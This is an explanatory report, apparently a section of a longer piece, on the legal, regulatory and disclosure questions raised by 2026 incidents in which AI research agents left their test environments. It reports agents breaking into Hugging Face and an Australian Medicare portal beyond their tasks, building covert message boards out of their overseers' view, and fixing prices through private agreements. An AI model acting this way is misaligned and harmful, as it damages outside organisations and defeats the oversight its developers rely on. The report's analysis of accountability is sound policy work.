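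Cause is harder to prove when the agents belong to different companies. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a clinic's booking server fails above 1,000 requests a second, and several companies' agents each send 400. If there are three companies, the server receives 1,200 requests and fails. Without any one company it would receive only 800 and keep working, so each company caused the failure. If there are five companies, the server receives 2,000 requests and would still receive 1,600 without any one of them, so each company can truthfully claim that its agents made no difference. Many US courts avoid this result by asking whether each defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

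The clinic may also not know whose agents they were. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his, and held both liable when neither could. But both hunters had been careless and were in court. A clinic that has logs from 50 unidentified agents cannot show that the people responsible for them were careless, or bring those people to court. Better agent IDs would therefore help victims get compensation, as well as helping operators block agents.

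Foreseeability depends on what the company knew at the time. OpenAI calls the July attack an outlier, and in early May few people would have predicted a message board in a package store. But on 27 June, OpenAI's staff learned that agents were using the store to move through its network. After that, it was much easier to foresee that agents might break into another organization's systems, even if nobody could have guessed which one. The published accounts also make it harder for other providers to claim that they could not have foreseen a similar incident.

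Hugging Face would face another obstacle because many US courts do not let a stranger recover purely financial losses for negligence without injury or property damage, and much of the cost of a break-in is staff time. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but the company has chosen not to sue.

European law will soon make it easier for some victims to claim compensation. EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the person can claim the full amount from any of them. Courts can also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but too technically complex to prove. However, only individuals can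 claim, and only for products that have gone on the market, so the directive would not help a company like Hugging Face or anyone harmed by a research model that its developer never released.

### When a customer's agent causes the harm

The law treats an agent as a tool, so the organisation that deploys it cannot simply blame the agent. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim from a passenger who had relied on wrong fare information from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but they would probably reject the argument too.

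Agents can also commit their owners to contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A hotel group whose agent ordered 120 mattresses instead of 40 could have trouble refusing the extra 80. The Act lets the group refuse them if both companies had agreed on a check for errors and only the seller skipped it, which is another reason to agree on such checks in advance.

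It is less clear who is responsible when a customer's agent abandons its task and joins other agents in something harmful. An employer is generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but often not for what they do entirely for their own purposes. Courts have no settled rule for applying this to software. A victim may have to show that the deploying organisation was itself careless, for example because it gave the agent more access than the task needed or ignored an alert. The organisation can blame a faulty model and the provider can blame the permissions the organisation chose, while the victim needs records that both of them hold.

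### Hacking law and intent

The US Justice Department has long prosecuted people who break into companies' networks (ABC News, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and it clearly covers a person who tells an agent to break into a company. But *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

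Prosecutors could point to what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June. That knowledge might show that the company was careless or even reckless, but it does not show that the company intended to enter another company's computers. Many of the agents' reasoning records identified the attack as outside their task, but prosecutors cannot charge an agent, because it is not a person, and the law has no established way to treat an agent's reasoning as its operator's intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar limit, because it requires a person who knows that the access is unauthorised.

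Victims can also sue under the US Act, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers a claim over its sandboxes and package store. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate over whether to use the existing Act, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or a new federal law, with no clear-cut answer. A new law could avoid the problem of intent by penalising a company that fails to take reasonable precautions against break-ins by its agents.

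### Prices that no person agreed

US law prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices. EU law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. When Anthropic's pricing agents set minimum prices in a private channel, they made an explicit agreement. A court would still have to attribute it to the sellers, but a seller that let an agent set its prices and kept the profits would have trouble denying responsibility for the agent's agreements. These laws mostly don't cover agents that only match each other's public prices.

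Agents that use the same marketplace may fall between these cases. In 2016, the EU's highest court considered Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system whose administrator had sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The court ruled that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the plan unless they had distanced themselves from it. It also ruled that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it. If an agent reads such a message and adjusts its prices, but no employee sees the message, a court would have to decide whether the company knew of it.

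California has gone further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and makes it easier to bring a case without first ruling out that the parties acted independently. Renting agents from the same provider does not by itself prove that two sellers have an agreement, though they might seem to share an algorithm. The sellers' prompts and the agents' messages would probably be the most useful evidence.

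### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026, after an investigation that began in August. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws, one against unfair competition and the other against public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger or obstruct the public.

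Both laws avoid some of the problems of a negligence or hacking case. California does not have to identify which agent caused each loss or prove that OpenAI wanted the attack. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had adequate safeguards. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges, as evidence of a continuing danger, that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

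California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

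The attorney general wants a court to order changes at OpenAI. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, he also wants the company to restore money that people lost and pay $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, the penalty would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

for each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted each of a million users who saw a misleading statement, it would be $2.5 billion. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he considers risky.

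OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing similar behaviour. It said it would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude hacked outside systems and that Google confirmed similar behaviour by Gemini. But a common practice can still be careless. In 1932, a US court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although few tugboats had them. OpenAI's repairs are a better answer to the request for court-ordered changes than other laboratories' incidents are, because California has to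 show that the danger continues.

The nuisance claim has some precedent in California, where an appeal court in 2017 upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint despite knowing its dangers. Still, these are allegations, and at least one differs from OpenAI's published account. California writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its technical report, OpenAI says it made the connection itself after one of its own security tools raised an alert.

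A few days before California sued, four campaign groups brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) covers incidents at several companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property. The complaint also cites a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, a victim could win a lawsuit and still not be fully compensated.

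Other states have acted too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the July model as "released", but OpenAI was testing it internally. The difference could matter under laws that cover only products on sale. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), its claims include negligence and strict liability, so the case may show how courts apply both to AI before anyone brings such claims over a group of agents.

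### The EU's powers and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which power most agents. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

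In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their agents had left test environments and attacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. On 6 December they had not begun. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

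The companies' strongest defence may be Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". But Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from the models' development, as well as their sale and use. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

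The exemption fits the research model behind most of the July attack well, because OpenAI did not intend to sell that model. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI sells Sol, and if Sol was already on the market in July, the tests did not come before its release. If OpenAI trained the models it sells in the same insecure environment, the Commission could also ask whether it assessed them properly.

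The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Commission may not be able to rely on this exception. The Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory meant to gather data on whether a system meets the rules. An agent that escapes onto the internet is outside the laboratory, but not as part of such a trial.

Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives deadlines of 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, but these come from a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but did not say when it was sent. Mandatory reporting to a regulator therefore doesn't guarantee that the public, or the owner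 of the affected website, will find out.

### Australia's late warning

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on its own breached an Australian portal that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents that the government released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from a national health institute, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

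OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and several national security bodies learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

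| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | up to 54 |
| From that record to the email | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

The government's delay was short compared with OpenAI's. The first 54 days are partly understandable, because OpenAI had to find one incident among billions of runs. The next 29 are harder to justify, since OpenAI already knew which government's system its agent had entered. An email to a public inbox was also a poor way to report the incident.

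Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He raised the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

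After the breach, Australia set up a taskforce and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what others found

OpenAI published a lot about the July attack, but outsiders were the first to make several of its agents' incidents public.

| Incident | First public account | OpenAI's disclosure |
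|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | Took responsibility on 21 July and published a full report on 26 August |
| Message boards in the package store | OpenAI, 5 August | Described them at a security conference |
| Posts on the German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters, early September | Confirmed them after Reuters' report |
| Medicare portal | Australia's prime minister, late September | Had emailed Services Australia on 10 September |

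OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face before 16 July, so it could not have announced it earlier. Its handling of the wiki was worse. OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully answer the claim about executives. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

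Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares the reports on the attack. OpenAI's 37-page report is almost entirely text and omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents. Hugging Face's is a few pages shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems. The prompt would be useful to other laboratories, especially since OpenAI later reported that production settings, including a different system prompt, made such attacks far less likely.

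US law probably did not require OpenAI to disclose any of these incidents. According to Newsroom America, laws in California, New York and Illinois require reports only of critical incidents, such as those that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They also cover some cases where a model makes a catastrophe more likely by deceiving its developer. California's law also covers a loss of control that kills or injures even one person. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage.

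### The terms of the outside review

OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to examine the agents' behaviour, but it set the limits of their work. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. It did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs.

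The investigators worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and they could ask for more. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI at first planned only one two-day visit. The investigators took no payment beyond free model credits.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the terms. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The public version paraphrases other passages, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators stated that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

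Wijk and colleagues argue that the arrangement with OpenAI sets an excellent precedent. They saw unredacted transcripts while OpenAI's investigation was still under way, and no law would have given them that access. The public account was embarrassing to OpenAI in many places, so the limits on the review did not turn it into publicity for the company.

But the investigators acknowledge a conflict. They worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and write that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. He wants dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they need. Peter Wildeford, who researches AI policy, compared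 the review to a plane crash investigation after someone had destroyed the wreckage. Most of the relevant transcripts survived, so the comparison goes too far, but he is right that a few days were not enough to read them.

In a footnote, the investigators mention hearing from several OpenAI researchers that the models had been making various kinds of improvised message boards since at least May. The agreed terms limited the investigation's scope, so they could not follow this up. Nine days after they published the footnote, other researchers revealed the posts on the German wiki.

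### Proposals for reporting, investigation and testing

| Proposal | Support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure of incidents | OpenAI | The company decides what to publish. |
| A legal duty to report incidents short of a catastrophe | Tyler Johnston of the watchdog Midas Project; New York legislator Alex Bores | Too low a threshold could bury regulators in trivial reports. |
| Outside review by invitation | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues | Investigators depend on the company's goodwill. |
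| Investigation with full access and no dependence on the company | Krueger | It needs legal powers, specialist staff and protection for trade secrets. |
| Testing before a company uses a model internally | METR, which argues that models can be dangerous before their release | It slows research and can miss behaviour that develops later. |

Johnston told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that expanding existing law would last longer. A workable threshold for reporting might be any case where an agent accesses an outsider's system without permission. This would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare cases but not an agent that cheats on a test inside its sandbox. A regulator could manage even 80 reports a year from one company. A duty to tell the affected organisation within days would be at least as useful, because it can repair the weakness.

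Aviation offers a model for independent investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, and the airline involved cannot edit its findings. In return, lawyers cannot use its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide their mistakes. An equivalent body for AI would address the investigators' worry about discouraging companies from letting them in, because companies would no longer have a choice.

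California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. The law does not require an outside test or government permission before internal use. Anthropic supported the law before it passed in 2025, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

A useful test would put a new model's agents in a closed copy of the research environment, including its shared services, and look for unsanctioned communication channels. The test would need repeating during training, because OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. It would also need many agents, because a small test can easily miss a rare behaviour.
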